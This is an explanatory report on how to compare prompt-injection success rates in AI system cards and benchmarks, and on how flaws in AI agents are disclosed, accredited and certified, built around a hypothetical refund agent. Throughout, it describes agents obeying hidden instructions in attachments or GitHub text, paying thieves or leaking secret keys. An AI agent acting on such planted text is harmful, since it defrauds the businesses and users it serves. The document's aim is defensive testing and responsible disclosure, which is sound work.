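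| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Fable 5.1 looks more than three times as vulnerable as Opus 5 under the earlier attacker, but less vulnerable than Opus 5 under the stronger one. Sonnet 5 has the lowest rate under both attackers, but Fable 5.1's is lower once the probes are on. A buyer who saw only one of these columns could easily pick the wrong model.

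The figures for Fable 5.1 also include answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which responds instead whenever a request triggers Anthropic's filters for blocking cyberattacks. In the test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the 9.26% rate mostly measures Opus 4.8. The rate is still a fair description of what customers get, because they receive the older model's answers too, but a customer whose work rarely triggers the filters might see a very different rate.

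Differences in who attacks, and under what rules, may also explain two results for Claude Opus 4.6 that seem to conflict. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to make an email agent running that model leak a secret, which nobody managed in 6,000 attempts. In results reported by VentureBeat, attackers had succeeded against the same model 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt. The challenge had only one goal, however, and the agent's instructions prohibited it from revealing credentials or running commands because of something in an email. The 6,000 attempts show that this secret was hard to get with the methods people tried, but that result can't be compared with a rate averaged over many goals.

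### What the system cards report

An organization that can't test models itself will probably turn to the developers' system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days apart in September 2026. Both contain results from the developer's chosen attacker and from a benchmark that Gray Swan runs.

| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
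|---|---|---|
| Company's chosen attacker | Shade, trained on the test scenarios | GPT-Red, OpenAI's own automated attacker |
| Attempts | 200 per scenario | Not stated; OpenAI gives an average per query |
| Safeguards in that test | Results with and without probes | Not stated |
| Result | 56.87% of coding attempts succeeded without probes, 12.80% with them | The model resisted 99.79% of the time |
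| Judge | Named only for a separate browser test, where a program checked the outcome | Not named |
| Attacks in the Gray Swan benchmark | 1,804 | 1,810 |
| Safeguards in the benchmark | General filters on, injection defenses off | A version with safeguards enabled |
| Success within 15 attempts | 1.0% | 8.5% |

On the shared benchmark, Claude Fable 5.1 resists attacks better than GPT-6 Astra. Comparing the two companies' own tests would suggest the opposite, that GPT-6 Astra is nearly immune and Claude Fable 5.1 is very vulnerable in coding tasks.

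The companies' own tests differ in almost every important way. Anthropic's attacker practiced on the same scenarios used in the test, which Anthropic calls deliberately permissive because a real attacker wouldn't know the target so well. OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, wrote prompt injections for training Astra, the model being tested. It had done the same for the previous generation, GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to its attacks. This is a sensible way to build a model, but it means that a high score against GPT-Red is partly a result of Astra's training against that particular attacker.

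The benchmark figures come much closer to meeting the two conditions. Gray Swan ran both tests, with 15 attempts and almost the same attacks. Anthropic left its injection defenses off, which should have favored OpenAI, so the difference in safeguards can't easily explain why Astra did worse. It would help to know whether any of the benchmark's attacks were originally written against close relatives of either model.

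The available benchmark figure for Google comes from a competitor, Anthropic. Anthropic's card gives 9.2% within 15 attempts for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best result there among other developers' models, most of which were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested those models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. Gemini's 9.2% and Astra's 8.5% are too close to rank the two models without knowing whether such safeguards were in place.

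The averages also hide differences between types of task. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it used tools. The refund agent works through tools, so the tool-use rate matters most to the shop, which should ask both developers for it.

Disclosure has improved quickly. Early in 2026, VentureBeat reported that an outside tester, Promptfoo, had found that the jailbreak rate for GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over longer conversations, and that OpenAI's own system card had no comparable measure of persistent attacks. By September, OpenAI was publishing a rate for 15 attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved on to newer models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026; *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026), so the September figures are useful mainly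 for showing buyers what to ask.

### Shared tests, and training for them

Gray Swan built its benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers. The attacks come from its public competitions, including the one that CAISI helped analyze. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept attacks that had worked on many models. The version in Anthropic's card has 37 scenarios in which attackers try to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing or destroying data or sending money. Because one organizer runs the same attacks on every model, a buyer has far fewer differences to account for when comparing results.

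One objection is that developers will train for the test, which they can do without cheating. OpenAI built a copy of the competition's arena to test GPT-Red on unfamiliar scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers. A developer with an attacker that strong can produce more practice material than any competition, all in that competition's style. A model trained on that material may be safer, but its score will probably overstate how well it resists other styles of attack.

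Tests also become less useful for comparison as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models score close to the maximum, which leaves too little difference between their scores to rank them.

The usual remedy is to keep the test cases hidden and replace them regularly. Gray Swan regularly holds new competitions and uses them to update the benchmark. Anthropic dropped some older models from its comparison, which let it report on nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Developers do something similar in their own tests. OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks from an attacker that it hadn't used to produce training data. Anthropic's browser test has 110 environments that aren't used in training.

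Replacing the test cases makes it harder to follow a product over time. If an agent scores 3% one year and 2% the next, the agent may have improved or the new attacks may be weaker. The organizer can check by running the earlier version of the agent on the new cases, but that comparison can be unfair. Anthropic points out that models that took part in a competition tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark, because people wrote many of the attacks specifically for them. It now leaves those models out of its results. Without a rule like this, a vendor that volunteered its product for public attack would look worse than one that didn't.

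Hiding the cases also prevents outsiders from checking whether they make sense. Chouldechova and colleagues discovered the harmless questions about dating apps only because Chu and colleagues had published their list. An organizer can get most of the benefits of both secrecy and publication by keeping the current cases secret and publishing each set after retiring it. The organizer also needs developers to promise not to collect the cases during the test, since a developer can see whatever a tester sends to a model on the developer's servers.

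A shared benchmark can help the vendor choose a model for the refund agent. To find out which of two refund agents is safer, the shop needs someone to attack both products, because the benchmark doesn't include either vendor's instructions or the refund limit in either payment system.

### What two reports must have in common

The shop also has to allow for chance. In the main test, the hidden instruction in an attachment worked in 7 of 20 runs. Suppose it works in 3 of 20 against the rival's agent. If the true success rate were 25% against both agents, a gap of at least four runs would still appear by chance in about one comparison in five. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the firm would need about 70 runs on each agent to distinguish a 35% success rate from 15%, and about 2,300 to distinguish 2% from 1%. Anthropic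 treats a similar gap in its computer-use test as noise. Attackers succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Claude Opus 5.

More attempts at the same goals don't make up for having few goals. The coding test had 8,000 attempts but only 40 scenarios, and another 40 scenarios might have given a noticeably different rate.

Before comparing two percentages, the shop should check that both reports include the following facts and that these match, except for the product and the results.

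| Fact | What both reports must state |
|---|---|
| Product | The exact version, its settings, which defenses were on, and whether another model sometimes answered |
| Goals | The full list, with what counted as success for each |
| Attempts | How many per goal, and whether testers reset the agent's memory between them |
| Unit | Whether the rate is a share of attempts or a share of goals |
| Attacker | Who or what attacked, with what instructions, knowledge, time and money |
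| Adaptation | Whether the attacker revised its attacks against this product, and whether the developer had trained the model against this attacker |
| Judge | Who or what decided, and how often a person found it wrong on this product |
| Counts | Successes and attempts for every goal, as well as the percentage |
| Honest requests | How many ordinary customers the agent served correctly, since an agent that refuses everybody has a success rate of zero |
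| Date | When the test took place |

Even careful testers get some of these facts wrong. Gray Swan found that runs it had labeled "without thinking" in earlier Anthropic cards had let the models reason before answering, because a default setting had changed. Anthropic published corrected figures.

The shop can fix some mismatches afterward if the firms kept detailed logs. If one firm made ten attempts at each goal and the other made 50, the shop can ask the second firm to recalculate its success rate from the first ten, provided the firm didn't change its method between attempts. If the firms used different judges, one person can review a sample from both. But if they had different goals or attackers of very different skill, no calculation will make the results comparable, and the shop would do better to pay one firm to run the same attacks on both agents.

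## Who should be told what a test found, and when?

The firm knows that a hidden instruction in an email attachment can make the refund agent pay a thief. The shop paid for the test, so it gets the report. But the vendor has to fix the product, the model developer may want to know why its model followed the instruction, and every other shop that uses the agent is exposed until a fix arrives. Telling only the client leaves those shops exposed, but telling everyone at once could alert thieves before the shops can respond.

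### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder privately reports a flaw to those who can fix it and publishes after an agreed period. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a loop in which the finder keeps asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one".

CERT/CC is a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Finders can ask it for help, for example when a vendor doesn't answer or a flaw affects several vendors. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* sets out the steps:

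1. The finder sends CERT/CC a report and asks for help.
2. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff lack time.
3. CERT/CC tries to reach the vendor and passes the report on.
4. CERT/CC plans to publish a note 45 days after its first attempt to contact the vendor, or on another agreed date.

The vendor can add a statement to the note, and CERT/CC prints that statement word for word. The deadline stops a vendor from putting off publication forever.

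A published flaw often gets a CVE number, from a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the list, and CISA pays for it. Many large vendors are authorized to number the flaws in their own products. CERT/CC prefers to leave the numbering to them, but in cases it coordinates, it assigns a number itself if the vendor declines or it is unclear who should. The numbers let security software compare the list with what a company has installed and warn about matches.

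### Why agent flaws are harder to report

The finder of a flaw in ordinary software can usually tell whose it is, but a flaw in an agent can involve several parties. In the refund agent, the model obeyed the hidden text, the vendor connected the model to a tool that paid without checking the return date, and the shop chose the $200 limit. The model's developer, the vendor and the shop could each reasonably blame another. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified.

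The firm can narrow down the cause by running the attack on the same product with a different model. If the attack then fails, the result is useful to the first model's developer. If it still works, the flaw probably lies more in the product's design. But the firm shouldn't wait for this result before reporting the flaw to everyone who can reduce the harm, starting with whoever can do so fastest. Here that is the vendor, which can add a check to the refund tool long before anyone can train a better model.

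The same attack may work on products from several companies. Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers found a way to extract training data from OpenAI's models and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. It probably would have helped, but it isn't clear whether anyone had warned Google, and a company can ignore a warning.

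Some flaws can't be fully fixed, so the usual sequence of report, patch and publication never quite finishes. Sinha and colleagues expect such flaws to need longer timelines and involve more parties, especially if anyone can download the model. They distinguish a class of weakness from each working attack, much as ordinary security already does with two catalogs. CWE lists types of weakness, and CVE lists particular flaws in particular products.

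A case from AI coding tools shows why both records are needed. BeyondMachines reports that the researcher Ari Marzouk found one class of weakness in more than ten products, which led to 24 CVE numbers. Customers can use those numbers to find out which products to update, but the maker of another coding tool wouldn't learn from them to look for the same weakness in its own design. For the refund agent, the class is "obeys instructions in text that strangers can write", and the attachment and the delivery note are two instances. The vendor can close each instance, but it should keep the class open in its records.

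### What happens to the reports

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Where policies did mention them, prompt injection was in scope 71% of the time, jailbreaks 27% and hallucinations 17%. Flaws defined by a broken security goal, such as unauthorized access to data, were in scope most often, at 91%. A tester is therefore more likely to be heard by reporting that "a stranger can take $200" than that "the agent can be jailbroken", even if both describe the same attack.

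A reporting channel doesn't guarantee that customers will hear about a flaw. The security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, showed that agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub would reveal secret access keys when they followed instructions hidden in text that strangers can post on GitHub. All three companies confirmed the findings, and Anthropic paid a bounty of $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

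Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic rated its severity 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 in November and added a note to its documentation. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first replied that it couldn't reproduce a "known issue", then paid in March 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies had issued a CVE number or a security advisory when the case became public in April. Customers still running an older version might never learn that they were exposed.

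The fixes were narrow too. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added warnings to the agent's instructions and Anthropic had blocked one tool, but that neither had removed the underlying weakness. GitHub called its flaw a known architectural limitation. Even if that is accurate, customers should still be told, because they can work around a limitation they know about. In this case they could have stopped giving the agent access to valuable keys.

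### One flaw, six vendors

In a second case, Wiz reported much the same flaw to six vendors within a month, which allows a closer comparison of their responses. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on July 8, 2026, describes how AI coding assistants could be led to change a sensitive file on a programmer's computer. In several of them, the approval prompt named only a harmless file. Wiz sells security software that detects the attack. The table gives each vendor's response, with days counted from Wiz's report to that vendor.

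| Vendor | First reply | Result by July 8 | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1 day | Fixed after 83 days | Yes |
| Google | Same day | Fixed after 85 days | Under consideration |
| Cursor | 3 days | Fixed after 98 days | Yes |
| Anthropic | 1 day | Rejected as outside its threat model | No |
| Augment | 12 days | No fix announced | No |
| Windsurf | 113 days | No fix announced | No |

Anthropic argued that the user had already chosen to trust the folder and had then approved the change. Wiz replied that people can't meaningfully approve a change to one file when the prompt names another. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* treats whether a tool should protect users from a deceptive folder as an open design question. Wiz has the better argument on consent, because the user couldn't have known what the approval covered.

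Anthropic and Wiz also dispute the facts. The day before publication, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a warning in version 2.1.32, nine days before it received the report. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, for its finding. An outsider can't tell which account is right without a shared record of what each side ran, so a flaw report needs to state the exact version and settings.

No vendor had a fix within CERT/CC's usual 45 days. A 90-day deadline would have given Amazon and Google enough time, but not Cursor.

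Vendors' habits are changing quickly. In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented related flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Anthropic released several patches and assigned a CVE number, Google gave its flaw the maximum severity of 10, and OpenAI changed its own setup and warned users not to trust the file involved. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, adds that Meged found three flaws in Anthropic's agent, each after the company had patched the one before. Google redesigned how its agent decides what to trust, which is closer to fixing the whole class of flaw.

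On July 28, Anthropic gained the authority to assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, Callahan reports in Forkast. In April, CISA official Lindsey Cerkovnik had called for AI companies to be "better represented" in the CVE program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. She has since joined Anthropic to run its vulnerability disclosure.

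The CVE Program is also trying out rules for AI companies that find flaws in other people's software. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires them to notify the supplier before going public. If the supplier can't assign CVE numbers itself, the AI company may assign one and publish the record after 72 hours, unless someone else already has. That is quick for a small supplier, and it would be too quick for the refund agent's vendor, which needed several attempts to find a working fix.

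### Who should coordinate?

Two groups of researchers agree that handling AI flaws requires better coordination but disagree about who should provide it. Shayne Longpre and others called for new centers dedicated to AI flaws in a 2025 paper, which Sinha and colleagues cite as the view opposing theirs. Majumdar and colleagues explain how such a center could tag each report and let organizations subscribe to the tags that concern them. For example, Meta might follow "Llama 3.3", and a government agency might follow "Impacts: Cybersecurity".

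In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give evidence that the present arrangements for reporting AI flaws work badly. They compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many forms asked for little more than the model's name, although developers told the team they also need the version, the product used to reach the model, and the location. Many AI researchers didn't know where to report flaws. The team also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

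Longpre and colleagues built a free flaw-reporting form to fix some of these problems. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to send even as evidence. The answers determine the later questions. Only six fields are required. The finder can then download the report or send it to several developers, databases and coordinators at once.

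Sinha and colleagues would extend the existing security channels instead. Those channels already have trained staff, contacts at thousands of vendors and years of practice with flaws that affect many products. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) report in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that most of the companies and groups that advised NIST on agent security in March 2026 also wanted it to extend existing frameworks. That preference was about security rules in general, and companies have a reason to prefer rules they already follow. A few of those who advised NIST, including Lockheed Martin, asked for a separate database of AI vulnerabilities modeled on CVE.

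The two sides have moved closer since 2025. The new form sends reports to existing bodies, including CERT/CC, and doesn't store them. Two of the form's designers work at CERT, in the same institute as Sinha. That institute has an interest in remaining the place where people report flaws, but it's apparently willing to receive reports through someone else's form.

The remaining disagreement is about scope. CERT/CC handles vulnerabilities, and the hidden instruction in the attachment is plainly one. It might well decline a case about unfair settlements for people who write in broken English, in which case the firm would need an AI incident database or the vendor's own complaints process. For now, the firm should use existing security channels for attacks and the wider form for everything else. A separate center would be easier to justify if the wider form received many reports that no existing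 body would take. Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether their form leads to more reports or faster fixes. They also warn that gathering flaw reports in one place would create a target for attackers, which is one reason they chose not to store any.

### What the contract keeps secret

Outside researchers can decide when to publish, but a hired firm usually can't. Testing contracts commonly make the report the client's confidential property and forbid the firm to discuss it without written permission. The restriction usually covers the findings, the attacks and the product's internal details, and sometimes the fact that a test took place. A vendor may give its customers a short letter confirming that a test happened, without telling them what the testers found.

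Some of this secrecy is sensible, because the full report on the refund agent contains the vendor's instructions, the shop's settings and a working method for stealing money. But a confidentiality clause with no exceptions also binds the firm if the vendor does nothing. The firm might know that rival refund agents probably have the same weakness but be unable to warn anyone.

The parties can avoid this by dividing the findings among four audiences before the test begins.

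| Audience | What it needs | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The complete attack, the starting state, the logs and the results of every run | The testers' notes on individual shop employees |
| Model developer | The attack, the model's version and settings, and whether other models also obeyed | The shop's name and its refund limit |
| Customers (the other shops) | The affected version, what a thief could take, what to change today and when to expect a fix | The wording of the attack |
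| Public | The kind of flaw, how much testing found it, what the vendor changed and what risk remains | The wording of the attack, or any shop's name |

The shop that paid for the test also gets the full report, apart from anything the vendor shared with the testers alone. The contract can then add exceptions to confidentiality that let the testing firm report a flaw to anyone able to fix it, go to a coordinator if the vendor doesn't respond, and publish an agreed kind of summary by a fixed date. If the vendor refuses to sign this, the shop will at least know before it spends any money that it can't use the results to warn anyone.

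### Publishing the attack

Publishing the full attack lets other vendors try it on their own products and lets outsiders check whether a fix works. The threat of publication also pressures vendors who would otherwise do nothing. Wiz reported the flaw to Windsurf on March 2 and got its first acknowledgment on June 23, about two weeks before publication.

Withholding details makes more sense for agents than for most software. Once an ordinary flaw is patched, publishing its details endangers only people who haven't updated. An attack on an agent may keep working in a slightly different form after the fix, as Guan believed would happen with Anthropic's tool. It may also work on products whose makers have never heard of it. But secrecy protects less than vendors tend to hope. Thieves already know that agents sometimes obey hidden text, and the firm's tester needed only half a day to get around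 the refund agent's first fix.

The firm should share the general idea of an attack more widely than the details needed to repeat it. Anyone defending an agent needs to know that attachments and delivery notes can carry instructions, and thieves gain little from reading this. The forged courier's report and the exact wording would save a thief days of work but be of little use to a shop.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language model systems, used a similar division. Its public material contains the test procedure, the scoring rules and prompts with the dangerous parts removed. Affected companies and reviewers can receive the full transcripts in confidence, along with a cryptographic commitment, a code computed from the files that shows whether anyone has since altered them. A reviewer can then check the summary against the originals, so a vendor can't dismiss it as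 unfounded.

### A timetable for the hidden instruction

Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, asks vendors to acknowledge a report within seven days. If a vendor doesn't answer at least three attempts, made by different routes over 30 days or more, Mindgard may turn to an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC. The timetable below adapts that policy to the refund agent, with an invented start date of June 22.

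| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A person at the firm confirms the stolen refund in the payment log |
| 1 | The firm phones the shop and the vendor, then sends both the full finding in encrypted form |
| 7 | The vendor acknowledges it in writing and names someone to take charge; the model developer gets its version; the vendor tells every shop to require approval for refunds that involve an attachment |
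| 30 | If the vendor still hasn't replied, the firm takes the case to CERT/CC |
| 45 | The vendor has a fix running for every shop, and the firm has attacked it again |
| 90 | The firm publishes the summary, whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw |

No vendor in the Wiz case produced a fix within the 45 days allowed here. But those vendors had to change software that runs on programmers' computers. The refund agent runs on its vendor's servers, so one change to the refund tool protects every shop. A CVE number is also less useful here, because the shops have no installed version for security software to check. The vendor should still request one if the CVE program will accept the flaw, so that other reports can refer to it.

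The other shops hear on day 7, before there is a fix, because they can protect themselves by changing one setting. A notice to hundreds of shops will probably leak, so it should name the setting but not describe the attack. If anyone sees a thief using the attack, the vendor should warn the shops that day and the firm should publish early. If the vendor has a plan with dates but needs longer, the firm can extend the deadline once, by 30 days.

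The firm wants to try the attack on the live agent during the live week of the test, and the shop would spoil that by changing its settings beforehand. In this example the live week begins on June 24, so the shop can reasonably wait two days. If it were three weeks away, the shop should protect itself at once and give up that part of the test.

Suppose the vendor releases its second fix as version 3.2 on July 13, day 21. The public summary, on September 20, could read:

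> In June we tested version 3.1 of this refund agent for a shop that uses it. Hidden instructions in an email attachment could make the agent refund an order that didn't qualify, up to $200 at a time. The attack worked in 7 of 20 runs on a test copy and in one of two attempts on the live product. Since July 13 the refund tool has rejected late refunds unless an employee approves them. When we then ran an adapted attack 20 times, the agent still tried to pay in five runs, and the tool stopped all five. We recommend that shops that connect the agent to other payment tools add the same check there. We are withholding the wording of the attack, but makers of similar products can ask us for it.

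The vendor will probably ask the firm to cut the sentence about the five runs, since no money moved. The firm should keep it, because it is the reason for the advice about other payment tools.

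## Who vouches for the testers, and what does a certificate prove?

Other shops that read the firm's public summary have to trust that the firm did its work well, because few of them could judge that for themselves. They can look for two kinds of outside assurance. Accreditation means that an independent body has found that a testing firm meets a published standard. A product certificate means that assessors have examined a particular agent and found that it met their requirements. A good firm may have tested a bad agent, so the firm's accreditation doesn't show that the product is good.

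### Accrediting the testing firm

CREST, an international nonprofit founded in 2006, accredits cybersecurity companies. On August 25, 2026, it launched Security Testing of AI, an accreditation for firms that test systems built on generative AI. CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, the competence of its testers, and its methods, tools, governance and quality controls (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). It also assesses how the firm identifies risks specific to AI and what evidence supports its conclusions.

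The standard defines the test target as the whole system, including the instructions, data sources, memory, tools and any other systems that the AI's output affects. For the refund agent, that means everything from the inbox to the payment processor. A firm that only sends prompts to a model would struggle to show that its methods cover all of this. But CREST assesses what a firm can do, and a client can presumably still hire an accredited firm for a narrower test.

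Applicants must already hold CREST's Penetration Testing Accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* says that firms outside CREST's membership can also apply. By requiring this accreditation, CREST has in effect sided with those who see agent red-teaming as a branch of security testing. The requirement suits tests of whether a stranger can steal refunds. But a group of linguists who could tell whether the agent shortchanges people who write in broken English would have to join with penetration testers to qualify.

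Four weeks earlier, CREST had launched another accreditation with a confusingly similar name, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, which covers how a testing firm uses AI in its own work. Simpson (2026), announcing it for CREST, describes two additions to the existing standards, one on how the firm governs AI use generally and one on how it uses AI in penetration tests. A firm could probably earn this accreditation by using a language model carefully to test ordinary websites, without ever having attacked an agent.

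More than 50 members had started the process by the launch. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the first ten firms, including ImmuniWeb, Packetlabs and Thoropass, had the accreditation by September 3. This accreditation doesn't cover testing AI, so holding it is no evidence that a firm can test an agent. Sentrium Security, a British firm, said at the August launch that it intended to apply for the accreditation that does cover testing AI.

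The firm testing the refund agent uses an automated attacker, so both accreditations are relevant. If the firm advertises that it is "CREST-accredited for AI", the shop should ask which accreditation it means.

Accreditation can also give clients somewhere to complain. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, says its existing complaints and discipline processes cover the July accreditation (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). If a firm let its automated attacker email real shoppers, for example, the shop could complain to CREST as well as go to a lawyer. One weakness is that CREST developed its AI standards with the industry it accredits. The firms know the work best, but they also have an interest in requirements they can meet.

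In Britain, a government agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), approves some testing firms itself. Its *CHECK Scheme Standard* has separate parts on the company, its technical methods and how it writes reports. The part on reports is the most useful precedent for testing agents, because two firms can follow similar methods and still report their findings in ways a buyer can't compare.

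### Certifying the product

In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a certification for AI systems. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. According to the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, the certification is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

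AIUC has had its own certificate for agents, AIUC-1, since 2025. The joint certification may work differently, but AIUC-1 is already in use and gives some idea of what a buyer can expect. If the refund agent's vendor applied for it, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The vendor chooses which agent to certify. The Cloud Security Alliance says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest.
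2. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's controls and help the vendor close them.
3. An outside auditor, whom the vendor chooses, reviews the evidence. Sensiba, an accounting firm that does these audits, says the auditor must examine the product's code, configuration and logs.
4. AIUC runs the technical tests, which include thousands of adversarial prompts.
5. The certificate lasts 12 months, as long as the agent goes through technical testing at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*.

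Fin, which makes a customer-service agent and holds the certificate, estimates that the whole process takes four to ten weeks. The Cloud Security Alliance estimates four to eight. The vendor pays for the certificate, although the buyer relies on it.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Some go beyond what a security tester would normally check. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, vendors must have third parties test for harmful outputs, including bias and deception, at least every three months. The shop could learn something from a certificate about unfair settlements that a firm hired to steal $5,000 would miss. But Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in the safety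 and society categories. The shop would have to ask whether anyone sent the agent complaints in broken English or whether the vendor only wrote a policy against bias.

The scope of the certificate matters even more. Zeltser points out that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors can decide what counts as part of the agent and which tools and data the assessment includes. If the vendor certified a version of the refund agent that can look up orders but can't pay anyone, the certificate would be genuine but almost useless to a shop worried about theft. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

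KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, had one of its own agents certified in 2026. The agent interviews staff by voice to collect their expertise. A KPMG representative, Aisha Tahirkheli, told CFO Dive that the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but didn't remove the risks, which is a sensible reading. KPMG lists Cursor among the other certified companies. Wiz found that in six coding assistants, including Cursor's, a harmless-looking approval could change a sensitive file. This doesn't count against AIUC's testing, because Cursor fixed the flaw and its certificate may be more recent or cover something else. A buyer would need to see the certificate's date and scope to know whether the testing covered the flaw.

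### How much the evidence matters

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that rates agents on 40 capabilities, such as protecting secrets or controlling actions with serious consequences. It separately grades the evidence that each one works, from documentation (the weakest) to independent testing (the strongest). An agent can earn up to seven "stripes", but no more than two unless someone has demonstrated its safety behavior in actual runs.

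Naik and colleagues tried the scheme on 30 publicly available agents, using language models to judge each one from its code and documentation alone. Seventeen agents got one stripe and one got two. For the other 12, the judges hadn't seen the files they needed to decide. When the judges looked at the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 results stayed the same. When the researchers changed which evidence the judges saw, only 11 of 22 results stayed the same.

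The scheme is new and nobody has validated its levels, so the ratings are weak evidence about those agents. The last result is still a reason for caution about any assessment in which the vendor supplies the evidence, because even very consistent assessors can reach a different conclusion when given different evidence. For the refund agent, a written rule that employees approve refunds above $200 is weaker evidence than a log showing that the tool blocked 50 attempts to get around that rule. If a certificate gives both the same tick, readers can't tell which one the vendor supplied.

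### Audits of AI developers

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that six companies that build AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements a voluntary accord the companies signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work before there is a common standard to audit against.

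An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits.

An audit of a developer, unlike a test of a product, typically checks whether the company follows its own safety rules and can produce records to prove it. For instance, the auditor might ask what the developer did after the testing firm reported that its model follows instructions hidden in attachments. The answer would be useful, since outsiders rarely find out what happens to such reports. But the auditor would have no reason to look at the refund agent, because the vendor wrote the agent's instructions and the shop chose its refund limit. The developer could therefore pass its audit even if the agent let a thief empty the shop's account.

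The reverse is possible too. The refund agent could survive six weeks of attacks because the payment software has good limits, even if the model's developer ignores its own safety framework. A shop might see any of these four documents from a vendor or a testing firm:

| Document | What the assessor examined | What the shop still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| CREST's AI-Enabled Penetration Testing accreditation | How a testing firm uses AI in its own work | Whether the firm can test an agent |
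| CREST's Security Testing of AI accreditation | The firm's testers, methods, tools and use of evidence | How thoroughly it tested this agent |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One agent and its vendor's controls | Whether the shop uses the same version, tools and settings |
| Audit of the model developer | The developer's rules and records | How the refund agent behaves |

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

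A vendor that pays for its own assessment can look for a lenient assessor. Zeltser points to SOC 2, a common type of report in which accountants examine a company's controls over its information systems. SOC 2 auditors compete for repeat business, and promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened the reports' credibility. Zeltser also compares AIUC-1 to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were too high.

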